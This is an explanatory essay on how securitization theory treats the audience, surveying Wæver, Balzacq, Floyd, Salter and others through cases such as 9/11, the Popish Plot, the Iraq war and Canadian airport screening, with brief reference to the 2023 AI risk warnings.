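# Audiences in securitization theory and the AI risk warnings of 2023

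## What is securitization, and what is the audience supposed to do?

Securitization is the process by which a political community comes to treat an issue as a security matter that justifies measures beyond ordinary politics. The term comes from international relations. Ole Wæver, a Danish scholar, used it in a 1989 working paper and set out the full theory with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security* (1998). The three worked together at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, so other scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School.

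The theory grew out of a dispute at the end of the Cold War between scholars who wanted security studies to stay with military force and others who wanted to add poverty, migration and the environment. Wæver agreed that a non-military problem could become a security problem. But he worried, as Baele and Thomson recount in *Securitization Theory*, that the field would keep adding problems until it covered all of politics. He proposed that scholars study how people turn a problem into a security problem instead of asking which problems really are security problems. The 1998 book applies that approach to five sectors: military, political, economic, societal and environmental.

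Wæver took his main tool from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had pointed out that people use some sentences to do things. Someone who says "I do" at a wedding, for example, is getting married by saying it. Austin's successors call such an utterance a speech act. On Wæver's account, a leader who calls something a security threat also performs an act, by claiming a special right to use whatever means will stop it. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) illustrates the point with road deaths. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, yet most societies accept the accidents as a fact of life and have treated terrorism as a primary threat since 2001.

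Scholars of securitization do not try to judge how large a danger is, so describing an issue as securitized does not imply that the threat is imaginary or that anyone has exaggerated it.

### The five parts

The American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 shows how the parts of the theory fit together.

The securitizing actor is the person or body that declares the threat, in this case the administration of George W. Bush. This is usually a government, but Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde also include bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups.

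The actor must declare an existential threat, meaning a threat to survival and not merely a serious harm. The administration presented terrorism this way, as a danger to the country itself rather than a series of crimes for the police to solve. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* gives the reasoning behind such claims: "if we do not tackle this problem, everything else will be irrelevant".

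The referent object is what the actor says is in danger and needs protection. Here it was the American state and its people. In the economic sector it may instead be a national economy, and in the environmental sector a single species or the planet's climate. The 1998 definition adds that the object must have "a legitimate claim to survival", so the actor has to name something that others already think is worth saving.

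Extraordinary measures are powers or actions that people would not accept under the normal rules of politics. After 2001 they included large surveillance programmes, the suspension of some civil rights, and war.

The audience consists of those whose acceptance the actor needs. To set aside the old rules, the administration had to persuade the public that the danger was of a new kind. It also needed Congress, which widened the government's surveillance powers by passing the Patriot Act in October 2001. Even this simple case has two audiences with different roles, since only Congress could grant the legal powers.

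### From ordinary politics to emergency, and back

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde place every public issue on a scale with three positions. An issue is non-politicized when the state does not deal with it and nobody debates it in public, as with children's names in many countries. It is politicized when it belongs to public policy and calls for government decisions and money, as road safety does. It is securitized when someone presents it as an existential threat that requires emergency measures and justifies action "outside the normal bounds of political procedure". De Wilde later reprinted the passage in his chapter *Environmental Security Deconstructed*.

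De Wilde calls securitization a stronger form of politicization because it puts an issue at the top of the agenda, but it also works against politicization. Politicizing an issue opens it to argument, whereas a government that has securitized an issue can tell its opponents that there is no time to argue. For this reason, the Copenhagen School generally regards securitization as a bad outcome and prefers desecuritization, which moves an issue out of security politics and back into ordinary politics. According to Critical Legal Thinking, some writers on climate change disagree, because they think the crisis is so grave that governments ought to securitize it to mobilize enough resources.

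Desecuritization, in which an issue leaves emergency politics, can happen in several ways. A security policy may work, so that life returns to normal. Priorities may shift even though experts' assessment of the risk has not changed, which de Wilde thinks happened to much of the environmental agenda. Or governments may take the threat seriously enough to build permanent institutions around it. Fire brigades, police forces and armies all hold special powers for emergencies, but "as long as the sirens do not howl" politicians argue over their budgets and working hours like any other item of public spending.

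### The move and its success

An actor who presents something as an existential threat makes a securitizing move. This attempt becomes securitization if the audience accepts it and fails otherwise.

In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, a 1995 chapter, Wæver wrote that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so". By that definition, nobody else had to agree. Three years later, he and his co-authors wrote that securitization happens "only if and when the audience accepts" the issue as a matter of security. Acceptance was now part of the definition, and it distinguished a securitization from a speech about danger.

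They claim only that nobody can securitize an issue by force alone, so the actor always has to argue the case to someone. This need not happen in a free and equal debate. In the same passage, they explain that every political order rests on coercion as well as consent, and that an audience may accept the case under pressure.

It is harder to tell how much acceptance they required. At one point they ask only that the claim "gain enough resonance for a platform" from which someone could justify emergency measures, even if nobody has taken them yet. On the next page they give a successful securitization three components: existential threats, emergency action, and effects on relations between states or other groups that follow when an actor breaks free of the rules. The Bush administration met the first test once Americans agreed that terrorism warranted special powers, but it met the second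 only when it used those powers and other countries felt the consequences.

Rita Floyd, a security scholar at the University of Birmingham, reports in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures* that many of her colleagues reject the stricter test because securitizing actors in liberal democracies do not always turn to exceptional policies. A government may be convinced of a threat and still meet it with ordinary legislation. Whether that counts as securitization depends on which sentence of the 1998 book one relies on, and the same question arises whenever a government responds to warnings of catastrophe with a new regulation.

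### What helps a move succeed

Success is never automatic, and the 1998 book names three facilitating conditions that make it more likely.

One factor is the form of the claim. A well-made securitizing move has a recognisable plot, with an existential threat, a point of no return and a possible way out. De Wilde argues that people can hardly securitize a risk when nothing can be done about it. If scientists reported that it was too late to reverse climate change, he suggests, their warnings would lose political force, and only its effects would be left to securitize.

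Another is the speaker's authority, which here includes the speaker's relationship with the audience as well as rank. When a president warns of an attack, listeners know that intelligence agencies are behind the warning. A private citizen with the same message needs another source of authority, such as expertise or fame.

The remaining condition is the nature of the threat, since some dangers are easier to present as threats than others. In 2001 the administration could point to an attack the whole country had watched. Environmentalists who warn of disasters several decades away have nothing comparable to show, and de Wilde observes that by the time events prove them right, it is too late.

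Authority also affects what a speaker can hope to achieve. A government that makes a securitizing move usually wants approval for something it can do itself. Private actors lack such powers. According to de Wilde, they need the media to draw attention to the threat, and they aim to change the priorities of society and government. He gives the example of Greenpeace, which got whaling onto the public agenda by presenting the Japanese and Norwegian fishing industries as an existential threat to whales. On the scale, that is politicization, and de Wilde thinks private groups may use the language of survival for this purpose. A securitizing move can therefore fall short of securitization and still achieve much of what the speaker wanted.

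### An audience in the definition but not on the list

The audience's acceptance decides whether a securitizing move succeeds, and Stritzel (2007) treats the audience as one of three elements on which the theory rests, together with the speech act and the securitizing actor. But Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde leave the audience out of their units of analysis, which are referent objects, securitizing actors and functional actors.

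A functional actor "significantly influences decisions in the field of security" without being the referent object or the one who raises the alarm. Examples include armies, mercenary companies and arms manufacturers in the military sector, and polluting industries in the environmental sector. In the case of terrorism, an airline that lobbied over new security rules would count as one.

Floyd examined functional actors in *Securitisation and the function of functional actors*. She found that the audience is missing from both the list and the chapters on the separate sectors, and that it appears in essentially one passage, which makes its acceptance decisive. Functional actors are on the list but have almost nothing to do. Most of those in the book do another actor's job. Arms manufacturers ask governments to securitize, armies carry out the measures, and polluters are the source of the threat.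 When Floyd asked Buzan in 2018 where the term had come from, he replied that the authors had "pulled [it] out of the air".

Floyd did find one role that none of these actors performs, which is opposing a securitization. The book mentions in passing "veto actors", who may contest a securitizing move or ignore it. Later scholars gave that role to the audience, but Floyd argues that it belongs to functional actors. In her view, an audience is whoever the speaker is addressing, and a securitizing speaker addresses only two parties, warning those behind the threat and promising protection to the referent object. Anyone else who supports or resists the move does so on behalf of others and is a functional actor. She includes parliaments in this group, along with scientists who supply the evidence and well-known campaigners such as Al Gore on climate change.

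The proposal gives functional actors a purpose, but Floyd has to give up the idea that the audience's acceptance decides the outcome. She points to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa in 2014 and 2015, when people in the affected areas strongly opposed the securitization that was meant to protect them. On her account, a state may override such objections because it has a duty to keep its citizens safe. That may well describe emergencies better, but it departs from the theory of 1998, in which a securitizing move does not become a securitization unless the audience accepts it. Most securitization scholars have kept the broader meaning of "audience", which can include a parliament or a body of experts if its acceptance matters.

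The broader meaning leaves open how to recognise an audience in practice. The 1998 book comes closest to defining the audience when it describes it as "those the securitizing act attempts to convince to accept exceptional procedures". This identifies the audience by what the speaker is trying to do, but leaves unclear whether a researcher should look at opinion polls, votes in parliament or the minutes of a ministry, or what to conclude when these sources conflict. According to Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka's *‘Securitization’ revisited* (2016), Wæver has since conceded that the term needs "a better definition and probably differentiation". Thierry Balzacq had already made this gap a central part of his critique of the theory in 2005.

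### Why 2023 is a useful case

In 2023 AI researchers and the heads of leading AI companies publicly compared the dangers of AI with those of pandemics and nuclear war. Within months the American president had signed an executive order on AI and the British government had hosted an international summit on AI safety. Most of the people who gave the warnings held no public office and could not order the measures they wanted, so they depended on others, including fellow scientists, the public, political leaders and officials, to accept what they said. Each of these groups left its own record of what it accepted.

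## Why do critics say the audience is undefined?

Thierry Balzacq published the best-known criticism of the Copenhagen School's treatment of the audience in *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005). Besides objecting to the missing definition, Balzacq argued that Wæver and his colleagues had borrowed a theory of language in which the speaker alone performs the act, and had then made the outcome depend on the listeners.

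### What a speaker does with a sentence

J. L. Austin distinguished three acts that a speaker can perform with one sentence. Suppose a lifeguard tells swimmers there is a strong current beyond the rocks.

The locutionary act is saying something meaningful. The lifeguard says a sentence about a current, and anyone who knows English can work out what it means.

The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying something. Here the lifeguard warns the swimmers. Promising, betting and naming a ship are other illocutionary acts. All such acts rely on conventions, shared by speakers and listeners, about what counts as a warning or a promise. Once the swimmers understand the lifeguard, he has warned them, even if they swim on.

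The perlocutionary act is what a speaker brings about by saying something, through its effect on what listeners feel, think or do. If a lifeguard's warning brings swimmers ashore, the lifeguard has persuaded them to leave the water. No convention can guarantee that result, because it depends on how rough the sea looks and whether the swimmers trust lifeguards.

Illocutionary acts can fail. Austin listed what they need to go well and called these requirements felicity conditions. There must be an accepted procedure, the right person must carry it out fully in the right circumstances, and those taking part should have the appropriate thoughts and intentions. A passer-by cannot name a ship by breaking a bottle against it. Someone who makes a promise without meaning to keep it has abused the procedure, but has still promised.

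### Balzacq's dilemma

In 1995 Wæver put security in the same class as bets, promises and the naming of ships. *WMD, WMD, WMD* (Oren and Solomon, 2015) says the most striking feature of this account is that securitization happens instantly. In this account, an official who declares an emergency creates it at that moment, just as a person who says "I promise" has made a promise.

The 1998 book kept this idea but also required the speaker to convince an audience, and convincing someone is one of Austin's examples of a perlocutionary act. In *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (2007), Stritzel finds both accounts on a single page of the book, which describes securitization as a process of building a shared understanding and, a few lines later, as the utterance itself.

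Balzacq objects that these accounts exclude each other. If uttering "security" is itself the act, the issue's status changes before anyone can reply, so the audience has nothing to accept. If the speaker has to persuade an audience, the utterance alone is not enough, and scholars need to find out what made the audience agree.

Wæver's example of betting suggests that an illocutionary act can require acceptance without becoming an act of persuasion. Someone who offers a bet has not made one until another person takes it, and the taker's reply is part of the convention of betting. But a gambler knows whose reply counts, and the 1998 book gives no rule for deciding whose acceptance counts in security.

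Stritzel thinks Balzacq made too much of fixed procedures. Wæver also drew on the philosophers Jacques Derrida and Judith Butler, who held that a speech act can break with convention and create authority the speaker did not have before. That answers the charge that Wæver treats security as a fixed procedure, like a wedding ceremony. It also makes the audience's role harder to define, since listeners who judge a speaker by rank or reputation rely on something that existed before the speech. Stritzel concludes that the theory contains two separate readings, an "internalist" one about the force of the words and an "externalist" one about the social process around them.

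### Persuasion and the Popish Plot

Balzacq treats securitization as a social process. He describes it as a strategic practice in which a speaker argues repeatedly, in terms that suit the listeners, until they see a development as threatening enough to need an immediate policy.

Whether a speaker succeeds depends on the audience, the context and power. The speaker has to start from what the audience already fears and believes. Context includes long-standing circumstances as well as recent events, and Balzacq holds that some dangers can hurt people whether or not anyone has named them. Both sides have power. A speaker may hold office or control information, and listeners may be able to grant or refuse what the speaker wants.

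His example is the Popish Plot, a Catholic conspiracy made up by Titus Oates, a disgraced clergyman who had studied at Jesuit colleges. In 1678 Oates swore that the Jesuits planned to murder King Charles II of England and put his Catholic brother James on the throne. Parliament declared the plot real and barred Catholics from both houses, and the courts sent more than twenty men to their deaths. A court convicted Oates of perjury in 1685.

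Oates had no office and a poor reputation, so his authority cannot explain why people believed him. His audience explains more, because English Protestants had grown up with the story of the Gunpowder Plot of 1605 and many blamed Catholics for the Great Fire of London in 1666. The context also helped him. James's conversion to Catholicism had become public a few years earlier, so the country faced the prospect of a Catholic king. In October 1678, Sir Edmund Berry Godfrey, the magistrate who had taken Oates's sworn statement, was found dead. Investigators also discovered that Edward Coleman, a Catholic courtier whom Oates had accused, really had written to the French king's confessor about advancing Catholicism in England. Politicians who wanted to keep James from the throne gave the accusations power by taking them up in Parliament.

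Oates's associate Israel Tonge had written against the Jesuits for years without causing a crisis. His accusation was much the same as Oates's, so the different outcome must be due largely to the circumstances, as Balzacq's account would predict.

The Oates case gives weaker support to another of Balzacq's arguments, that many security claims break Austin's rule of sincerity. Oates certainly broke it, but an insincere promise is still a promise, so a speech act theorist can accept that a liar made a real securitizing move.

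### Which audience, and when?

Charles II, the supposed victim of the Popish Plot and the head of the government, did not believe in it. He questioned Oates himself and caught him in errors of fact. Yet he let executions go ahead while Parliament and much of the public demanded them. Whether "the audience" accepted the plot therefore depends on whether the king counts as part of the audience.

Stritzel described the general problem by asking which audience is most relevant in a given case, when it is relevant, and why. Stritzel also asked what follows if there are several audiences, and when exactly a speaker has persuaded one.

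His own example, the American campaign against organized crime from the early 1950s to the late 1960s, shows how hard these questions are to answer. The main securitizing actor was the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, which worked largely in the background, while the better-known Federal Bureau of Investigation doubted that a mafia-like organization existed. The narcotics bureau had the largest collection of data on organized crime, and officials in Robert Kennedy's Justice Department relied on it. The bureau also questioned witnesses in secret before public hearings. Its audiences therefore included other officials, legislators and the public, and a researcher looking for a single moment of acceptance would have to choose one group and one year from nearly two decades.

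There is also no agreed sign that an audience has been persuaded. *‘Securitization’ revisited* points out that nobody has explained how to measure the "resonance" that the 1998 book requires. The article discusses a proposal by Jackson, who studied human and drug trafficking in Central Asia and suggested treating a change of policy as the indicator. But policies can change a little or a lot, so the researcher still has to decide how much change is enough. The test also risks being circular, because a researcher who infers acceptance from a new policy cannot then use that acceptance to explain the policy.

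Stritzel also asks what happens when the speaker is a dictator. The 1998 book allows that people may accept a claim under pressure, but he argues that a shared belief in a threat ought to be voluntary. Under a dictatorship, silence may mean agreement or fear. Some groups may never get the chance to refuse, because existing power relations have settled, before a debate begins, what anyone can say.

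### A passive audience that decides the outcome

Even where scholars agree on who the audience is, they disagree about what it does. According to *Social Securitization Theory* (Côté, 2015), the audience in most versions of the theory waits for the securitizing move and then either accepts or rejects it. It does not ask questions, bargain over the measures or offer a different account of the threat.

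In *Agents without agency* (2016), Côté compared this picture with 32 empirical studies of securitization and found much more active audiences in them. The title refers to how the theory gives audiences a decisive role but little capacity to act. Côté proposes centring the analysis on the exchange between speaker and audience, and treating listeners as contributors to both the definition of the threat and the choice of policy. This fits the case studies better, but it blurs the line between actor and audience, since a legislator who rewrites a government's account of a threat is doing part of the securitizing actor's job.

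*The securitization audience in theologico-political perspective* (2019) instead defends the contradiction that the audience is both passive and decisive. It compares the audience to a congregation that answers a prayer with "amen". The worshippers only respond to someone else's call, yet the rite needs their response. The article calls this a "paraconsistent truth", after a kind of logic in which accepting one contradiction does not commit a person to accepting every other statement. The comparison shows how an audience can matter without taking the initiative, but a congregation hardly ever withholds its amen, and in securitization theory the audience must be able to refuse.

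Oren and Solomon give the audience a more active role, in which it repeats a phrase rather than judging arguments. They studied the months before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when officials constantly repeated the phrase "weapons of mass destruction". Journalists and the public took it up, and the American Dialect Society chose it as the word of the year for 2002. Oren and Solomon compare the audience to a crowd singing along at a concert. On their account, the shared chant created the sense of a grave Iraqi threat without anyone having to be persuaded by evidence.

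This keeps Wæver's idea that words perform the act and still gives the audience a part in it. But many people who repeated the phrase did not support the invasion. They may have accepted that there was a threat but rejected the measure, and a researcher who counted repetitions would miss the difference.

### Keeping the act apart from its effects

Juha Vuori, who teaches international politics at the University of Turku, defends the speech act in reply to Balzacq. In *Securitization as a context-changing speech act* (2025), Vuori argues that scholars who emphasize the social process risk merging a speech act's conventional effects, which change people's rights and duties, with its natural effects, which change what people feel, believe and do.

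Deterrence depends on natural effects. A government can threaten an enemy, but no convention ensures that the threat will deter it. A declaration of war also has conventional effects, because once the proper authority has made it, soldiers and citizens have new obligations, however they feel about the war. Securitization can have both kinds of effects, and Vuori wants researchers to study them separately. They can identify the illocutionary force of a statement from the act itself and the conventions behind it, but they need other evidence to learn whether the statement persuaded anyone.

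The separation lets researchers compare what securitization does in different countries without first reconstructing everything that caused it. It also keeps responsibility with the speaker, who chose to invoke security. Vuori can also explain why a failed move matters, since it becomes part of the context for the next one. If a government has exaggerated one threat, people may doubt its next warning.

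Vuori gives up explaining why audiences agree. He also rejects a change in behaviour as a test of success, although that is the easiest kind of evidence to collect. His account still needs an audience, because he accepts that new rights and duties take effect only when others recognize them. He separates listeners who can offer moral support from those who can change rights and duties. That answers Balzacq's dilemma by assigning each half to its own field of study, but a researcher still has to find out whose recognition counts in each country.

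### Judging by what the actor does

Floyd denies that a securitization's success depends on the audience's assent, and proposes a different test in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures* (2016). The test counts a securitization as successful when an actor identifies a threat that justifies a response, the actor or someone the actor instructs then behaves differently, and the actor cites the threat to justify the change. The measures can be quite ordinary. Floyd objects that the Copenhagen School calls security a construction of political actors but lets scholars decide when those actors have succeeded.

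Floyd works through six scenarios to show that assent is a poor test of success. In each, the speaker either warns an aggressor or promises to protect the referent object. If an aggressor heeds the warning and backs down, the government need not act, so the securitization fails because the audience accepted it. If the aggressor defies the warning, the government may well act, and the securitization succeeds. The government may also do nothing for people who accept a promise of protection, or act even though they reject it. As an example of acting without acceptance, Floyd cites the invasion of Iraq, where there was no evidence that ordinary Iraqis wanted the United States to free them. She concludes that there is "no conclusive relationship" between acceptance and success.

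The scenarios do not prove this much, because an enemy state is not part of the audience the 1998 book refers to. Iraqis' views of the invasion do not show whether Congress or American voters accepted the case for it.

Floyd's criterion makes research easier. A scholar can look for a statement, a change in behaviour and a stated reason that connects them, in a dictatorship as well as a democracy. But Floyd gives up the distinction between securitization and ordinary politics that the Copenhagen School wanted to keep. She thinks this is a problem only for scholars who believe they understand security better than the people who practise it. Her version still involves some agreement between people, because leaders rarely carry out a policy alone and have to give reasons to those who do it for them.

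She also limits securitizing actors to those who can act on a threat or order others to act. Anyone else who uses the language of security makes what she calls a "securitizing request". Most of the researchers who warned about AI in 2023 would be making such requests. By her criterion, securitization would begin only when a government or another body with the power to act declared the threat and responded to it.

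### Securitization without assent

Balzacq himself later weakened the link between securitization and the audience. In an article on the European Union's fight against terrorism, he argued that securitization can occur or develop without the assent of an identifiable audience (Balzacq, 2008). He proposed that scholars look less at speeches and more at policy instruments, the tools governments use to deal with a public problem. His main case was the exchange of information between authorities.

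Other scholars had been making similar arguments. Didier Bigo argued that officials had helped to securitize immigration through routine work such as population profiling. Jef Huysmans later used the phrase "little security nothings" for activities like collecting data and watching security cameras. None of these looks like an emergency measure on its own, and nobody asks the public to approve each one, but together they can lead a state to treat a group of people as a danger.

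This approach captures changes that a study of speeches would miss, such as officials extending a database or sharing its contents more widely long after the debate that created it has ended. But the approach is hard to reconcile with Balzacq's 2005 claim that effective securitization centres on the audience. It also removes audience agreement as the test that separated a securitization from a failed attempt. If routine administration can securitize an issue without anyone's agreement, scholars need some other way to tell a security practice from ordinary regulation.

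*‘Securitization’ revisited*, which Balzacq co-wrote, still describes the audience's agreement as necessary for people to share the view that something is a threat, but it also calls for more thought about how threats might spread without explicit assent. It advises researchers who face several audiences to look for the one that ultimately empowers somebody to act.

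## How can the audience be divided?

Researchers have to tell audiences apart before they can find the one that empowers somebody to act. Balzacq and several scholars who build on his work divide audiences by what each can authorise. Mark Salter, a political scientist at the University of Ottawa, instead divides them by the setting in which they hear the claim, because voters, ministers, auditors and scientists expect different kinds of argument.

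### Moral and formal support

In 2005 Balzacq distinguished two kinds of support that a securitizing actor may seek. Moral support is agreement that lends a policy legitimacy but does not authorise it. Formal support is an institution's decision to authorise the policy, such as a vote in parliament. A government planning a war usually wants both, because without the vote it may lack the legal power to send troops, and without the public's moral support it takes a political risk by sending them.

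Balzacq identifies the audience that matters most by asking which one has a "direct causal connection" with the desired goal. The researcher starts with what the actor wants to do and works back to whoever has to agree. For a military campaign, Balzacq thinks this is the national legislature, because a state can go to war without the UN Security Council's approval but not without its own legislature's.

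Different goals can require different audiences. A government that wants households to store food for an emergency has to persuade the households, because a vote in parliament would not be enough to get the food stored.

The word "direct" causes some difficulty because voters can influence a decision to go to war without authorising it. Politicians know that voters can remove them from office. If legislators approve a war mainly because their voters are afraid, the test identifies the legislature but misses the voters whose fear explains the decision.

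### Britain and the invasion of Iraq

Roe (2008), in *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, applies Balzacq's distinction to Tony Blair's decision to join the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Roe divides securitization into an identification stage, when an actor persuades people that an issue is a matter of security, and a mobilization stage, when the actor seeks agreement to extraordinary measures. The public can give valuable moral support during identification, but Roe concludes that Parliament's formal support for the measures was more important.

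Opinion polls from the time show why it helps to separate the two. LSE's *British political identity and Iraq* reports that, before the invasion, polls consistently found a majority who thought Iraq posed a threat to the United Kingdom. Yet according to Democratic Audit's *Public opinion, legitimacy and Tony Blair’s war in Iraq* (2017), most respondents opposed the use of force for most of the period from January 2002 to March 2003. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, by Balzacq and co-authors, says that Blair won the formal agreement of Parliament but lacked the moral support of public opinion. The polls suggest, more specifically, that the public supported his account of the threat but not the war.

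Public opposition did not stop Blair. Democratic Audit calls him an "executor", the political scientist Douglas Foyle's term for a leader who thinks public support is desirable but not necessary. On 18 March 2003 the House of Commons approved his policy by 412 votes to 149. Blair (2003) moved the motion in his *2003 Statement on Iraq*, asking MPs to recognise that Iraq's weapons and its defiance of the United Nations threatened "international peace and security", and to support the use of all means necessary to disarm the country. MPs therefore voted on the threat and the measure together, so Roe's stages need not be separate events, though a researcher can still treat them as separate questions.

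Parliament's role was also less formal than it seems. A constitutional convention held that Parliament should support a war, and Blair would have found it hard to ignore MPs. But no statute required the vote, because the power to send British forces to war belonged to the Crown and the prime minister exercised it.

### Legal and political audiences

Wertman and Kaunert (2022), in *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, criticize earlier scholars for naming several kinds of audience without explaining why an actor needs some but not others. They argue that if researchers can always add another audience, the list becomes "a bottomless pit", and no leader has time to persuade everyone on it. They therefore ask where each audience gets its power to confer legitimacy, and they find two sources.

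The formal audience, also called the legal audience, is the body with authority under the state's own rules to order the measure. A political audience has no such authority, but the securitizing actor or another audience regards its support as essential. Sometimes its lack of objection is enough.

Two Israeli attacks on nuclear reactors show how much a leader's beliefs affect who counts as a political audience. In 1981 Prime Minister Menachem Begin ordered an Iraqi reactor destroyed without first telling the Reagan administration. When Ehud Olmert decided to attack a Syrian reactor in 2007, he gave considerable weight to whether President George W. Bush would object. The measures were similar, but the United States was a political audience only for Olmert.

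The paper's longest example is Austria-Hungary's decision to attack Serbia in 1914. After the assassination of the heir to the throne on 28 June, Foreign Minister Berchtold and the chief of staff, Conrad, argued that Serbia threatened the empire's survival and that only war would remove the danger. Emperor Franz Joseph had sole authority to declare war, which made him the legal audience. The empire's two parliaments had no power over foreign affairs.

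The emperor set two conditions of his own, the agreement of the Hungarian prime minister, Tisza, and Germany's promise of help if Russia defended Serbia. Germany promised this on 6 July. Tisza had opposed the war because he feared Russia, but he changed his mind after hearing of the German promise and an inquiry that found Serbian involvement in the murder. Even then he insisted that the empire send Serbia an ultimatum before attacking. Serbia rejected it, and Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July. Tisza and the German leaders had no authority over the decision under the empire's constitution, but the empire waited for their support before going to war, and Tisza also changed how the war began.

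One body can be an audience and a securitizing actor at the same time, which Wertman and Kaunert call "positional duality". In May 1967 the Israeli army asked the government to approve a pre-emptive attack on Egypt. Ministers agreed that the Egyptian forces were an existential threat but would not approve an attack without American support. The government was the army's legal audience, but it also had to make the case to Washington.

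Their approach is easier to apply outside democracies than a rule of always looking for a parliament. In August 1990, for example, King Fahd of Saudi Arabia obtained a ruling from the country's religious establishment before he let in American troops to protect his kingdom from Iraq.

The legal audience is usually easy to find, since a researcher can look up who has the authority. A political audience exists only in somebody's judgement, so the researcher needs memoirs, minutes or interviews and may not be able to identify it until long afterwards. Leaders may also delay a decision by claiming that they need someone's consent.

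By Wertman and Kaunert's own definitions, the British House of Commons was a political audience in 2003, because the law did not require its consent. Yet they cite its vote as an example of formal support that is both necessary and sufficient. They do distinguish legally required support from political support when they discuss the Oslo Accords of the 1990s. Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin legally needed only his government's approval, but he asked the Israeli parliament for its support to give the agreements wider legitimacy.

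### Problems, policies and politics

Léonard and Kaunert (2011), in *Reconceptualizing the audience in securitization theory*, connect audiences to policymaking. They use the work of John Kingdon, an American political scientist who studied how issues reach the top of a government's agenda. Kingdon described three largely independent streams.

In the problem stream, people try to get a condition recognised as something the government should deal with. The policy stream contains the proposals that specialists discuss and revise, often for years before any politician wants them. The politics stream includes elections, changes of government, campaigns by pressure groups and the public mood. A major change becomes likely when the streams meet, so that a recognised problem has a workable proposal at a time when politicians want to act. Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window, and it may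 close quickly.

Each stream has its own audience. In the problem stream, a securitizing actor has to persuade other decision-makers that the threat deserves attention. In the policy stream, specialists and technocrats judge proposals, and they respond best to arguments about knowledge, rationality and efficiency. In the politics stream, the audience is the general public and the politicians who take the decision. A minister could therefore convince the cabinet of a danger but fail to get a plan adopted because officials think it would not work.

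Léonard and Kaunert tested the model on a 2003 British proposal to send asylum seekers to processing centres outside the European Union. The government failed to persuade other British politicians, its own asylum specialists, or other European governments and much of the European public. The case shows where to look for resistance, but because the proposal failed in all three streams, it cannot show which failure was decisive or whether success in two would have been enough.

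### Salter's four settings

Salter's approach comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to theatre. Goffman observed that people present themselves differently to different audiences and speak more freely backstage, among colleagues, than in front of the public. Salter applies this to security, using "setting" to mean a social context with its own rules about who may speak, what may be said and what is heard.

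Salter names four settings, each with its own audience: the general public in the popular setting, political decision-makers in the elite setting, officials and auditors in the technocratic setting, and academic or technical experts in the scientific setting. "Bureaucratic" and "technical" are loose names for the last two, and "technical" is easy to confuse with "technocratic". Salter chose four because it was the smallest number that would separate the groups in his main case, and he does not think that every issue has exactly four settings.

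A speaker with authority in one setting may have none in another. The Minutemen, volunteers who patrolled the American border with Mexico, had some success convincing part of the public that illegal migration was a security threat, but they took no part in academic or professional discussions of border security.

The claim can change as it moves between settings. Intelligence officials expressed uncertainty about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Some of that uncertainty disappeared when officials summarised the evidence for politicians, and more disappeared when politicians presented the case to the public. Salter thinks the ordinary workings of a large government can explain this without any conspiracy.

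The outcome may also differ between audiences. Salter gives the example of global warming in the 1980s and 1990s, when warnings could succeed with scientists or officials and still fail with politicians and the public.

An audience can be hard to classify. In *When Securitization Fails* (2011), Salter discusses Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon plan to search public and private records for signs of terrorism. Scientists and officials in the defence department and the National Security Agency supported it, but it failed when the debate reached the popular setting. Wertman and Kaunert point out that the audience Salter treats as popular here was the United States Senate. Senators answer to voters and argue in public, but they also decide what the government may spend, so it makes more sense to count them in the elite audience whenever they vote on a law or a budget.

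### Four questions about acceptance

Salter does not think that an audience simply accepts or rejects a securitizing move. He judges how far it has succeeded by asking four questions:

1. How far is the issue still debated as ordinary politics?
2. Does the audience accept that the threat is existential?
3. Does it accept the proposed solution?
4. Does the securitizing actor receive new or emergency powers?

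Salter later stressed that people must see an issue as a political matter before anyone can lift it above ordinary politics. A lively debate after a warning may therefore mean that the warning has put a neglected subject on the agenda, or that it has failed to end the argument. To tell which, a researcher has to know whether people were debating the issue before the warning.

Salter separates the threat from the solution because people often accept that a threat exists without accepting the proposed solution. After 2001, Americans widely agreed that al-Qaeda was an existential threat and that the government should handle airport security. Travellers, airlines and privacy experts still objected to how the government screened passengers.

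Salter is stricter about new powers than the Copenhagen School, which required only that a claim gain enough resonance to make emergency measures possible. He considers resonance too unstable to evaluate, because a researcher would have to guess which measures a government might have taken, so he requires an actual change in policy, budget or official discourse. This leaves open how large the change must be. But the researcher looks separately for belief in the threat, so a new law does not automatically count as proof of that belief.

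He also thinks Roe leaves too much out by asking only whether an audience accepts that an issue is a matter of security and that it requires extraordinary means. An audience might accept both and still reject the particular measure proposed.

The four answers help show where an attempted securitization failed. Salter calls it an internal failure when the audience does not see the issue as political or the threat as existential, and an external failure when it refuses the solution or the powers. He does not say how many favourable answers a securitization requires, and he expects the threshold to vary between settings.

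### Airport security in Canada

Salter developed his approach in a study of the Canadian Air Transport Security Authority, the agency that screens airline passengers. Before September 2001, airlines did this work under national standards, and airport security rarely became a political issue, even after a bomb in a checked suitcase destroyed an Air India flight from Canada in 1985. Investigators blamed weak baggage screening and the failure to match luggage with passengers.

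The attacks of 2001 changed this quickly. Parliament created the agency in March 2002, and by the end of the year it had taken over all passenger screening. Salter regards this as an easy securitization. People had watched the second plane hit the World Trade Center on live television, and all four audiences accepted that the danger called for a larger government role.

But the agency had a narrow mandate. Its staff could look for prohibited items and check the identity of some people entering restricted areas. They could not use profiling or police methods. Transport Canada, the federal transport ministry, set detailed rules for the screening.

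During two official reviews in 2005 and 2006, the agency's executives asked for more powers. They emphasised the terrorist threat and argued that passengers would be safer if screeners could study behaviour, receive intelligence and work more flexibly. In effect, they wanted to turn a screening company into a counter-terrorism agency. Salter counts this as a new securitizing move because they cited an existential threat to justify those powers.

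The elite audience was the transport minister, who had appointed three experts to review the law that created the agency. More than 40 organisations and individuals sent in their views. The operator of Montreal's airports opposed any wider mandate because it feared losing control of its operations, and some airports wanted to take over part of the screening themselves. Salter sees their argument as an attempt at desecuritization, since it treated screening as a routine service. The agency replied that airports also ran car parks and rented out shops, and that security would be weaker if it were mixed with such business.

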